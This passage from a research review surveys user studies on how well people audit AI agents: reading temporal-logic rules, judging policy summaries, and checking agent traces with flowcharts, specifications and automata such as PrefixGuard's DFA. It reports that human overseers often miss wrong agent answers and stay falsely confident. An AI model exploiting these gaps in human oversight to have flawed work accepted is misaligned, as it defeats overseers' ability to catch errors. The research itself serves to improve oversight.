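Participants were usually right about valid rules, but they were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed blue to lose. An auditor with the same bias would tend to approve unsafe systems. Experience helped only somewhat. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether right or wrong.

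In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this by making people work through examples. One group of participants had to draw three winning routes before calling a rule valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. A second group did the same and also learned from the software whether their routes obeyed the rule. A control group answered without having to draw routes. The 55 participants averaged 65%, with no significant difference between the groups. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because there were only two possible answers this time and guessing would give 50%.

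Judging whether a single trace satisfies a formula seems to be easier. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers did this task. They already knew linear temporal logic, a version of which Huang and colleagues use for their rules. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found higher accuracy than in their own study, though people still had more trouble with traces that broke the formula. Checking traces is also the part of the work that software can do for an auditor.

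None of these participants saw an automaton. A diagram with 14 states and a risk for each may well be easier to judge than a formula with 40 symbols, but the experiments are a good reason to test this.

### How well people understand summaries of a policy

Studies of game-playing policies show people something closer to a state diagram, but many test only whether people can follow the rules. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants worked out what a decision tree would do in the CartPole task, and *ReShap* (2026) set 50 people a similar exercise with Ms. Pac-Man. Someone can work out what a policy will do without noticing that one of its rules is bad.

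*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) tested something closer to a risk judgement. Participants watched examples of an agent moving through a grid, then predicted whether it would succeed from an unfamiliar starting point. They were right 63% of the time after seeing random examples, 64% after critical moments, and 69% after seeing what the agent would do from alternative situations. With 17 to 21 people per group, these differences are too small to favour any one type of summary.

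*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared Hasse diagrams, which show which tasks must come before others, with a baseline of abstract policy graphs, one per agent, shown side by side. Participants who saw the Hasse diagram gave better answers to questions about how the agents coordinate than those who saw the graphs. They also had a table of assignments and a written list of ordering rules, so the diagram may not account for all of the improvement. Still, participants with the graphs had to work out the coordination by comparing several pictures. An auditor who wants to know whether the customer consented would have a similar difficulty with a diagram organised around the risk of task failure.

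### People who check agents' work

No published experiment seems to have given auditors an automaton extracted from an agent's runs and measured whether they found more problems. Recent tools for auditors mostly take other forms. *LEDGER* (2026) draws a graph that links each of an agent's claims to the evidence for it, and *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) provides an AI assistant that answers questions about the record but can't change it.

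The closest experiment is in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They could always open the full trace, and they also received a flowchart, a citation summary or a specification. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows, with a frame around repeated work. The citation summary was a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed what a correct answer required and which assumptions the agent had made.

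| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart, the summary most like a state machine, was the worst at exposing errors. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The evidence is weak, because the percentages for wrong answers rest on about 23 judgements per summary and each summary came with different tasks. The flowchart also showed only a single run and had no risk scores. Risk scores might have drawn attention to the errors, but they might also have made a wrong answer look more trustworthy if the agent reached it through low-risk states.

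In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary trace display with a new interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Twelve new participants made 48 judgements with each, and were right 37 times with the new interface and 35 times with the old one. The reported averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the improvement came entirely from accepting more correct answers. They caught errors faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

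*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy among 36 people overseeing agents. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A state machine might help if it pointed them to the right part of the trace, as the phone-repair diagram does, but it could also be another source of false reassurance.

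Checking agent runs by hand is slow, so there is time to be saved. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two trained annotators needed 25 to 50 person-hours for one pass through 20 research-agent runs, or one to two and a half hours per run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports from interviews with 17 developers that people in practice rely on spot checks instead of full reviews. An automaton's risk scores could guide those checks, but PrefixGuard's GRU ranks risk better than its DFA in all 24 settings, so an auditor who only wants to know which traces to read first would do better with the GRU's scores. The DFA's state diagram is worth adding only if it helps her find problems once she opens a trace, and nobody has measured that yet.
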